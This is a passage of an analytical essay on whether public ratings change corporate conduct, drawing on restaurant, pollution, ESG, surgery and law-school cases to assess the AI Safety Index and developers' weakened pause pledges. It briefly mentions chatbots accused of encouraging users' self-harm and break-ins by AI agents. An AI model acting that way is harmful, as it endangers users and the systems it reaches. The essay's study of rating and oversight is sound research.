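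Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced that result and extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contaminated eggs from one large farm. Cases in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were falling well before the county issued any grades. Neighbouring counties that introduced no grades had the same decline. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County. When the researchers applied the original method to the rest of southern California as if it had introduced grades, they found a reduction of about a quarter, as large as the one the method showed for Los Angeles.

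In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, though not compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Restaurant chains could have spread better habits across county lines, but cases were already falling before the grades existed, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

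The grades may still have prevented some illness. Ho and colleagues found that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so sounder methods could not detect even a large effect. They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. Higher scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, though, because the Transparency Policy Project reports grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

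### Pollution ratings

A 1986 law requires American plants in certain industries to report their annual releases of about 650 toxic chemicals. The government publishes the figures, without grades, as the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s, and supporters often credit the publicity. But the law applied to all such plants at once, so researchers have no untouched group to compare them with, and no comparable figures exist from before the law.

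Researchers have looked for indirect evidence that the US Toxics Release Inventory changed company behaviour. The economist James Hamilton found that companies named in the first release, in June 1989, lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell furthest went on to cut emissions more than others in their industries. Investors' reactions may have prompted those cuts, but the companies with the worst news may also have had the most room to improve. Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts might be an artefact of the reporting threshold, because a plant that uses slightly less of a chemical can drop below the threshold and out of the Inventory while still polluting.

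The Inventory did give researchers emissions figures for companies with and without ratings. In 2001 KLD, the American rater, extended its environmental ratings to the 1,000 largest listed companies in the United States, and in 2003 to the next 2,000. It chose them by size, so no company volunteered. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used the expansion to follow several hundred companies. Those that received a poor first rating cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was strongest in heavily regulated industries and among companies with cheap ways to improve. The main worry is that KLD based some of its poor ratings on emissions, so a company might have been rated poorly after an unusually dirty year and then returned to normal regardless of the rating.

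Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, used the same expansion to test whether companies also respond when their competitors are rated. Among 252 companies followed from 2000 to 2004, a company's emissions were on average about 6.6% lower for each percentage-point increase in the share of its competitors that were rated. Unrated companies responded only in heavily regulated industries, such as chemicals and mining, and poorly rated companies responded only where regulation or competition was strong.

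The estimated effect is hard to believe, since a ten-point rise in the share of rated competitors is associated with a halving of emissions. This may be partly because Sharkey and Bromley measured emissions as the logarithm of each company's total plus one pound. On that scale, a company that goes from 20,000 pounds to none counts about fourteen times as much as one that halves its emissions, so a few extreme cases can dominate the average. They also found that companies with good or neutral ratings cut emissions at least as much as those with poor ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that shame drives the response. Because ratings were not randomly assigned, they called their findings on regulation and competition preliminary.

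Indonesia provides the strongest evidence that publicity can reduce pollution. In June 1995 its government launched PROPER, which rated factories by colour, from gold (best) through green, blue and red to black (worst). The programme carried no fines or rewards of its own. According to Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure*, the share of pilot factories complying with pollution rules rose from 35% to 51% in less than two years.

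*Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2009) compared factories in Indonesia's PROPER ratings programme with a control group, and estimated that the programme reduced two standard measures of water pollution by about 32%. Factories responded quickly, and those with poor records responded most. But the study measured concentrations, which a factory can lower by diluting its waste with clean water. The government had not chosen the factories at random, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways. The government also issued the ratings, so managers of factories with the worst rating, black, could reasonably have feared inspections as well as bad publicity. PROPER collapsed during the Asian financial crisis of 1998, before anyone could measure its long-term effect, and the government revived it in 2002.

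### ESG ratings and the cost of money

ESG ratings are supposed to work through investors. A downgrade should lead some funds to sell, the share price should fall, and managers should then change their conduct to win the funds back. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) tests each step on 4,679 changes in MSCI's ratings of 3,665 American companies between 2013 and 2020. It compares each company with itself before the change and with companies whose ratings stayed the same.

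Two years after a rating change, funds with an explicit ESG aim held 13.1% less of a downgraded company and 17.1% more of an upgraded one. Share returns also fell short by as much as 3.78% in the 19 months after a downgrade. But companies did not change their investment in plant and equipment, and their environmental and social practices did not clearly change. Only their governance changed, improving after downgrades and worsening after upgrades. A 2024 version of the study reports the same main results.

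One explanation, which the researchers suggest, is that companies made the easiest improvement. Changing a board committee takes less effort than changing a supply chain. Another is that governance scores had been falling before the downgrades and might have recovered anyway. The practice scores also come from MSCI and feed into its ratings, and the researchers caution against interpreting this part of their results as causal.

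The weak response makes sense because little money was at stake. In September 2020 the ESG funds owned less than 0.2% of the total value of the companies in the sample. If they held 0.2% of a company and sold 13% of that stake, about one share in 4,000 would change hands. Berg and colleagues had warned in their study of rating disagreement that conflicting ratings give companies mixed signals about which improvements investors will reward. That was probably not the main obstacle here, because the funds' holdings followed MSCI's ratings and responded little to four competing ones.

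Lenders may have more influence. Steffen's *Do Debt Investors Care about ESG Ratings?* describes a study of American companies whose ratings changed because a rater revised its method, not because of anything new about the companies' conduct. Interest margins on the downgraded companies' loans rose by about 12.5% compared with those of other rated companies, which would raise a margin of 4 percentage points to 4.5. But these margins come from trading in existing loans, so a company would pay more only when it next borrowed. The results are preliminary and don't show whether the companies then behaved better.

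Cheaper capital can also reward the wrong companies. In *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026), Dennis Bams and Bram van der Kroft argue that ratings give credit for promised sustainability improvements that do not arrive even many years later. Investors who favour high ratings then make capital cheaper for companies with poor records, which gives other companies a reason to promise more.

### Ratings that did harm

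In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and it later added figures for each surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see things about a patient that the databases don't record.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year. Ninety have a 1% chance of dying. The other ten have a 10% chance because they are frailer in ways the state's formula misses. If he turns those ten away, his recorded death rate falls on average from 1.9% to 1%, although his skill is the same, and the ten may do worse without surgery. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons admitted they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

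*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994. It followed all elderly Medicare patients admitted with heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom they operate on but not who has a heart attack. The one clear benefit of the report cards was that sicker patients more often went to teaching hospitals. But surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. Studies that counted only patients who had surgery had found dramatic improvements in New York.

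The study covers only two states and the first few years. Hospitals may have improved their care later, and the researchers mention anecdotal evidence that some did. Even so, the study is a strong reason not to judge a rating by its published numbers.

A good rating can also lead a company to do less of what it was rated well for. BYU Marriott (2022) describes a study of 379 companies that KLD rated in the early 1990s, in which those with high marks for philanthropy then cut their charitable giving by 25%. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, who carried out the study, attribute the cuts to the attitudes of the time. Many investors thought that a company's money belonged to its shareholders, so a reputation for generosity was a liability. The ratings drew these investors' attention to giving that the companies might otherwise have continued.

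### Who reacts, and under what conditions?

Customers react to a grade they see when choosing. When the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores in San Francisco, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants compared with others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second. An investor who sells shares has less effect, because somebody else buys them. Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* and found good support for the idea that shareholders influence companies by pressing managers directly, but only partial support for the idea that moving money between companies does so.

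Regulation seems to make third-party ratings more effective. Sharkey and Bromley found that unrated companies responded to other companies' ratings only where the law was already demanding. They cite research showing that when a regulator fined a few companies for water pollution, pollution across the state fell by far more than those companies' share. A poor rating may similarly make a company in a regulated industry expect an inspection.

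Managers may respond to a rating because it gives them new information. In *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?*, Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda (2004) surveyed PROPER factories and found that an important effect of the programme was to improve managers' information about their own plants' pollution. None of these studies isolates the separate effects of pride, embarrassment or pressure from staff. The nearest case is American law schools, which at first denounced the *U.S. News* rankings but later changed their priorities to suit them, because applicants and employers used the rankings.

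Four conditions recur in these cases: a simple grade, a measured outcome, a user who can act on the grade, and an improvement that is cheap to make.

| Rating | Simple grade? | Measured outcome? | User who can act? | Cheap improvement? | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Partly, through inspection | Diners | Often | Higher scores; effect on illness disputed |
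| PROPER | Yes | Yes, water pollution | Neighbours, press, government | Often | Large fall in pollution concentrations |
| KLD's environmental ratings | Fairly | Partly, including emissions | Ethical investors | At some companies | Probable fall in emissions |
| MSCI's ESG ratings | Yes | Seldom | A small group of funds; perhaps lenders | In governance | Governance only, if at all |
| Heart surgery report cards | Yes | Yes, deaths | Patients, their doctors, insurers | No; refusing patients was cheaper | Harm to the sickest patients |
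| AI Safety Index | Yes | Seldom | Few so far | For published policies | Unknown |

The heart surgery case shows that measuring an outcome is not enough when the rated party can choose which cases count. The table contains only hypotheses, because six ratings that differ in many other ways cannot show which condition matters most.

On this evidence, the AI Safety Index is most likely to lead developers to make easy changes, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or naming their outside testers. It is less likely to lead a company to delay a profitable model. The index lacks users who act on its grades, and large customers could fill that role. For example, a bank could ask every AI supplier to explain its lowest grade before signing a contract.

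### How to test an AI scorecard

A good experiment would need many more developers. A rater could score 60 and randomly assign them to three groups of 20. It would publish the first group's grades, send the second group its grades privately, and withhold the third group's for two years. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of publicity. Comparing the second and third would show whether managers learn from the grade itself, as they seem to have done in Indonesia.

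To test whether AI safety grades change company behaviour, researchers would have to measure conduct without relying on the scorecard or the companies' reports. They could run the same undisclosed safety tests on every company's released models before and after the grades came out, and record whether outside testers had access before each release. Counting serious incidents would work badly because there are too few of them. Los Angeles County had about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, which was too few for researchers to tell reliably whether restaurant grades worked, and serious AI incidents are rarer still, at least in public records.

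The real Index covers nine companies, including nearly all the leading developers, and publishes every grade. The companies it leaves out are poor comparisons. Cohere is much smaller and already has a score from SaferAI, and Amazon has one from Stanford's Transparency Index. Unrated developers may also prepare for a rating of their own, which would hide part of the Index's effect.

Three of the nine companies were added after the first edition, so a researcher could compare how their conduct changed after that with how the original six companies' conduct changed. But the Institute chooses companies mainly by capability, and a developer whose models have just become more capable has other reasons to hire safety staff, including new laws and larger customers.

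Even randomly choosing which of the nine companies' grades to publish would reveal little about whether publication changes behaviour. Suppose the Institute published four companies' grades and withheld five, and three of the four then improved, against one of the five. If four of the nine companies were going to improve anyway, a random draw would produce a gap at least that favourable to the published group one time in six. A change of chief executive or a lawsuit at a single company could also change the result.

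The Institute could learn more by randomising its advice. Its staff could draw up 20 modest improvements for each of the nine companies, publicise ten chosen at random, and hold the rest until the next edition. If companies adopted 27 of the 90 publicised improvements and only 13 of the 90 others, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The result could still exaggerate the benefit, because a safety team with limited time might do the publicised tasks first and postpone others it had already planned. To check for this, the Institute could ask each company beforehand to deposit a sealed list of its planned safety work with an outside party.

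## When do companies improve the score and not the conduct?

A developer that follows a rater's advice may change one document and nothing else. Sociologists have studied this kind of response for half a century, mostly outside business ratings. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them. Meeting those expectations brings legitimacy, which helps them get money and survive. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, so managers keep the official structure and let staff work in their own way, a separation Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

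Once the gap exists, managers have a reason to avoid inspection. Meyer and Rowan noted that outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along with this and accept credentials at face value. They expected decoupling mainly where outputs are hard to judge, as in schools and research units. A laboratory's safety procedures are harder to judge than a factory's product, because customers can see whether the product works but few people can see whether the procedures do.

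A gap between a company's policy and its practice, known as decoupling, need not be fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who believe in a policy often work informally to make things run well. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals under the same outside pressures. Where companies left the response to local managers without central coordination, some gaps were deliberate and others were unplanned.

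### Two kinds of gap

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two gaps, one between policy and practice and the other between means and ends.

A policy–practice gap occurs when a company announces something and does not do it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many large American companies, under pressure from shareholders, announced plans to buy back their own shares. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many never carried out the plans, especially where the chief executive had power over the board. Investors kept welcoming such announcements even as evidence of the gap accumulated.

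In a means–ends gap, the company does what it promised, but the promised activity does not achieve its purpose. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which made a serious effort to monitor its cocoa suppliers for child labour and help the children it found. Many years later, the system had not substantially reduced child labour on the farms.

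Monitoring can narrow a policy–practice gap, because an inspector can check whether a buyback or a training course took place. It does much less to narrow a means–ends gap. A rater who checked only whether Nestlé's system existed and operated would have given it high marks. Bromley and Powell warn that pressure to evaluate such activities leads organisations to add departments, reform themselves endlessly and divert money from their main goals.

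Uniform standards may even widen the gap between score and conduct. Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared four companies (two in mining, a water utility and a tobacco company), using 81 interviews and 70 documents. The two that investigated local conditions and adapted their programmes came closer to their social goals than the two that standardised them. The sample is small, and the researchers judged success largely by what managers and the intended beneficiaries said. But the finding is a problem for raters, because a standard procedure is far easier to score than a programme adapted to local conditions.

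### How law schools worked backwards from the ranking

Social scientists call it reactivity when people change their behavior because someone is measuring it. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied reactivity at American law schools, which *U.S. News* has ranked since 1990. The magazine based 40% of a school's score on its reputation in surveys, 25% on selectivity, 20% on graduates' jobs and bar exam results, and 15% on resources such as spending and library books.

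Almost every school broke its rank down into these parts and looked for the ones it could improve. Espeland (2016) calls this reverse engineering in *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification*. Some schools encouraged applications from people they would reject. If a school that admits 300 of 2,000 applicants attracts another 1,000 with no chance of a place, its admission rate falls from 15% to 10%, although the same students enrol. Schools also took in more students in the second year, when their test scores no longer counted. To improve their employment figures, some counted any job at all, hired their own unemployed graduates until the reporting date, or paid law firms to hire them.

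Schools also made real changes. They gave more scholarship money to applicants with high test scores, which raised the scores of the students they enrolled. Espeland notes that whether these were the best students to admit became a secondary question. This kind of reactivity is harder to spot than false reporting because the numbers are accurate and the school has changed its conduct, though only in ways that raise its score.

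Espeland expects manipulation when a published measure brings important rewards, when it is far removed from the goal behind it, or when that goal is very hard to reach. She expects less when managers consider the measure legitimate, have time to make real changes and get credit for effort. Annual rankings don't allow enough time, since a reputation may take decades to improve. Her evidence, mostly from interviews, reveals the methods schools used well, but it cannot show how much of any school's rise in the rankings came from them.

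### Reporting the harmless parts

A company can also mislead with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) measured this at 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. The researchers used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates how much environmental damage a company does and which pollutants and resources account for it. For each company they calculated

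selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of total damage those indicators cover

An earlier draft, by Marquis and Toffel, gives the example of a railway company with 27 relevant pollutants. The company publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, and looks very open, but those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage. Its selective disclosure is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that published only its few worst figures would get a negative number.

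Companies that did more damage disclosed less selectively. In the draft, an increase of one standard deviation in damage went with a fall of about 0.1 in selective disclosure, nearly half of that measure's standard deviation. The researchers attribute this to scrutiny, since heavy polluters attract campaigners and have more to lose if they are caught hiding something. The number of environmental groups in a country and the strength of its civil liberties made no difference on average, but both were associated with less selective disclosure among the more damaging companies, as the scrutiny explanation predicts. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange also disclosed less selectively.

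Part of the main result may come from how the measure is calculated. Greenhouse gases account for most of the damage a cement maker does, and many companies publish their emissions anyway. A cement maker that reports carbon and little else therefore looks candid on this measure. The researchers adjusted for industry, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it. The finding about campaign groups is harder to explain this way.

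More recent evidence shows companies raising their ESG scores without reducing pollution. Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu's *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (*Journal of Finance*, 2025) follows American industrial plants that their owners sold under environmental pressure. The buyers faced less pressure and often had supply relationships or joint ventures with the sellers. Pollution from the plants did not fall after the sales, but the sellers' ESG ratings rose and they talked up their environmental policies to investors. A rater who tracked the plants instead of the companies would have recorded no improvement. Bams and van der Kroft's finding about unkept sustainability promises supports the same conclusion.

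### Can an empty promise come to bind?

Some scholars consider even insincere promises useful. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue that a company's "aspirational" talk about its ideals can stimulate change, because employees and critics can hold managers to their word. Change may also come from a safety officer who was appointed for show but takes the job seriously. András Tilcsik observed a similar effect in a government agency in post-communist Europe that at first used a new budgeting method only on paper. The specialists it hired to keep up appearances believed in the method, and eventually the agency followed it.

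Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found a similar pattern with human rights treaties in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*. Governments that ratified treaties did not generally treat their citizens better afterwards, and some treated them worse. But countries with stronger links to international campaign groups did improve. Progress depended on campaigners who could cite the treaty when pressing a government to keep its promises.

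AI developers' promises have bound them to some extent. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, obliged it to add safeguards when its models reached certain levels of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes AI developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

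SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The electronics makers in Greenpeace's guide lost some points if they missed a deadline, but an AI developer that expects to miss a commitment can now remove it from its framework beforehand.

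### The pledges to pause

As legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised all of these companies except xAI for weakening their pledges to pause at danger thresholds.

The change is clearest at Anthropic. In its 2023 policy, the company acknowledged that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to the Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix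 on "Commitments Related to Competitors", along with a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as increasing transparency and accountability.

Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its pledge is that a company that stops alone may achieve nothing. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, leaving the world "less safe". Anthropic had also hoped that the industry would agree about the risks, but it had not. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

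The other companies' documents contain similar conditions:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival.
- Google DeepMind's 2024 framework included putting development on hold among its options if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready. Its 2025 revision warned that its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some safeguards protect society only if everybody applies them.
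- Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk Meta could not reduce. The Institute's reviewers judged that Meta has since retreated from this.

The companies have a point about unilateral pauses, since one developer stopping does not remove a danger that others could also cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of a joint pause. But the Institute notes that they would act only if several companies in several countries stopped at once on verifiable terms, and that nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause. Rivals were already competing in 2023, and a pledge that lapses under competition gives outsiders little protection in the circumstances they worry about most. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

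Anthropic publicly lowered its promise, which is more honest than keeping one it did not intend to honour, so this is not decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. But the result can look like progress to a rater. Meta rose in the Index after expanding its framework, and Anthropic still received the best grade for safety frameworks, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Raters who only counted a framework's components would probably have missed the retreat, which the reviewers caught because they read for substance.

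### Making cosmetic improvement harder

**Outcome measures.** Organizations find it harder to raise their scores through changes on paper when raters measure results, unless the organizations report those results themselves. Law schools manipulated their graduates' employment figures until lawsuits and pressure from Congress led the American Bar Association and *U.S. News* to demand details, such as whether a job was temporary or at the school itself. Outsiders who run AI safety benchmarks need to keep some questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

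**Unannounced checks.** The best evidence comes from Gujarat in India, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team re-test some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut emissions. The researchers changed several things at once, so the re-testing may explain only part of the effect. An AI rater could copy the re-testing by testing models without warning through ordinary customer accounts, though this would miss models that a company uses only internally.

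**Changing indicators.** *U.S. News* stopped publishing some of its weights so that schools could not calculate how much they would gain from each trick. This also prevents readers from checking the ranking. A rater could instead keep most indicators fixed so that editions can be compared, and replace a few each time, announcing the new ones only after the cut-off date for evidence.

The Index already compares companies' promises with their practice on whistleblowing, where it grades the published policy, its quality and the company's record separately. Meta's policy did reasonably well on quality, but the reviewers marked Meta down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a former employee to criticise the company. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

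The Institute could extend this comparison to safety frameworks by keeping a dated list of each company's commitments and recording which ones it has kept, missed or withdrawn. It would have to avoid punishing companies for making promises. Mistral, for example, should not come out ahead of Anthropic just because it has no framework and so nothing to withdraw. One solution is to give an untested pledge a little credit, and more when the company makes a sacrifice to act on it, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. A company that withdrew a pledge would lose the credit it had earned, but would not score lower for it than a company that had never made one.

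## Which lessons fail to carry over to frontier AI developers?

The older ratings relied on things that AI raters lack, such as thousands of companies to compare and a long record of failures. A rater could still keep a dated list of promises for an AI developer as easily as for a drug company.

### Checking grades against events

Borrowers default often enough for credit raters to test their grades. At S&P's long-run rates, about 10 of every 1,000 investment-grade borrowers would default within five years, compared with about 150 of every 1,000 rated below investment grade. If both groups defaulted at the same rate, anyone could see that the grades did not separate safer borrowers from riskier ones.

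AI developers have not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that most worries the AI Safety Index's reviewers, so the Future of Life Institute has no such events to test its grades against. Even if these catastrophes began to happen, nine companies would provide very little evidence about whether the grades predict them. Suppose the four best-graded companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the other five each have a 1 in 100 chance. The grades would then be excellent, because they separate companies whose risks differ tenfold. But five years would give the rater only 20 company-years of evidence on the first group and 25 on the second, too few to show that difference reliably.

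chance of no catastrophe at all = 0.999^20 × 0.99^25 ≈ 0.76

About three times in four, the rater would therefore learn nothing about whether its grades were any good. If one catastrophe happened, it would probably be at a low-graded company, but even if the grades were worthless, that would be true five times in nine, because five of the nine companies have low grades. The rater would have to wait 200 years before it could expect ten catastrophes in the low-graded group.

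A clean record would also be weak evidence of safety. Even if none of the nine companies caused a catastrophe in five years, the risk could still be as high as 6.4% per company per year, since a risk of that size would produce a clean record about one time in twenty (0.936^45 ≈ 0.05). At that level, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the following year would be 45%.

These figures assume that the companies' risks are independent and constant, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Developers copy one another's methods, so 45 company-years contain less information than 45 independent trials. Each year's models are also more capable than the last, so a safe year with old models is weak evidence about new ones.

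One of the clearer lessons from KLD's ratings is that records of past harm predict conduct better than policies do. That lesson does not carry over to AI catastrophes, for which a rater has only precautions to grade, and this makes AI rating much harder.

Smaller harms happen more often. Plaintiffs in a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits accuse OpenAI, Google and other companies of running chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves. But the Future of Life Institute warns that many such harms are difficult to attribute or compare between companies. Raters could also count near misses, as aviation authorities do, such as the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026.

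Near misses are useful for finding faults, but a good record on small accidents can mislead. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, it had gone seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work.

### Only nine companies

ESG raters rely heavily on comparing companies with one another, which is unreliable with so few frontier AI developers. If the Index converted its scores to letter ratings using MSCI's formula, removing Anthropic would raise OpenAI and Google DeepMind from AA to AAA and Meta from BB to BBB, even though none of the three had changed anything. The Institute avoids this problem by using an absolute standard. Whatever standard raters use, there are too few developers for methods that need large samples, such as estimating which indicators predict trouble.

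In one respect, the small number of frontier AI developers makes rating them easier. In a year, ten researchers could spend more than one person-year on each of nine companies, while MSCI would need about 9,400 analysts to study its 8,500 companies as closely. Raters of AI developers can therefore read every safety framework in full, follow up each incident and explain each score. If there are several raters, they could also specialise, as Azarmsa and Shapiro's model suggests they should when readers use more than one rating.

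However, familiarity with the companies can bias reviewers. An expert reviewer probably has an opinion of OpenAI before grading it, but is less likely to have one of an obscure bottling company. The Institute could not solve this by removing company names, because the evidence would identify the companies.

### Who could act on a grade?

ESG ratings are supposed to work through the stock market, and until recently several leading AI developers were private. By early December 2026, six of the nine companies in the Index belonged to listed groups. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and Alibaba have been listed for years. Z.ai (Zhipu) listed in Hong Kong in January. xAI merged with SpaceX in February, and SpaceX went public in June. The AI business was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising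 a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

The other three are at different stages:

- OpenAI filed confidential papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It expects to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.
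- DeepSeek has hired a bank to prepare a Shanghai listing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). In the meantime it has raised $15 billion privately, nearly double its initial target (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026)).
- Mistral raised €3 billion from private investors in September, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) reports that it aims to list, without giving a date.

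Publicly listed companies are somewhat easier to rate. They have to disclose the main risks to their business, and they have a strong reason to be accurate because investors can sue over false statements. However, these disclosures concern risks to investors and may leave out harm to everyone else.

Listing on a stock exchange has created less pressure for safety. Investors seem to respond mainly to capability. Z.ai's market value passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) in June after the company released GLM-5.2, which ranked second in the world on a web development leaderboard (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). The next month the Index's reviewers gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment.

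Many shareholders cannot act on a safety grade. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reported that index funds tracking MSCI's indices had ten trading days to buy SpaceX shares, whatever their investors thought of the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, so other shareholders cannot outvote them.

Investors probably have more influence over a company before it goes public. A fund about to put new money into a company can demand something in return, whereas a shareholder who sells on the stock exchange only passes the shares to someone else. OpenAI may therefore be more open to investors' questions now than in a few years, as may DeepSeek and Mistral, which both failed the Index.

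OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, and Kitson describes it as competing with Anthropic for them. A bank that buys AI has lawyers and a risk department, so it can use a detailed grade better than a diner choosing a restaurant can. But a bank that chose its supplier by grade would choose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which also make the most capable models. Customers could put real pressure on those three only by setting a minimum standard and refusing to buy from any developer that missed it.

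Some customers instead press developers for fewer restrictions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost the contract as a result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that some insurers exclude harm caused by AI altogether, because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. A letter grade won't change their minds, because insurers need a probability of loss to price a policy and a grade doesn't provide one.

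AI developers depend on a small number of researchers whom their rivals would gladly hire, so employees may have more influence here than in most industries that older raters have covered. Employees also own shares, and *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading. Employees whose savings depend on the share price have a reason to stay quiet about a bad grade, but those who have already sold enough shares can more easily afford to resign. No study has measured which effect is larger.

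Governments have far more power over AI developers than over the companies in most ESG ratings. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department acted under an export-control directive. No law ties such an order to a private scorecard, but a grade could still influence which companies officials examine.

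The pressure on AI developers is different from the pressure on drug companies or restaurants, but not obviously weaker. A rater that wants to influence developers should probably write for corporate buyers and for staff before stock-market investors.

### Six months is a long time

The Access to Medicine Index comes out every two years, which suits an industry where developing a drug often takes a decade. The AI Safety Index comes out twice a year and still has trouble keeping pace with model releases. Anthropic alone released four models between the Summer 2025 and Winter 2025 editions, which were less than five months apart.

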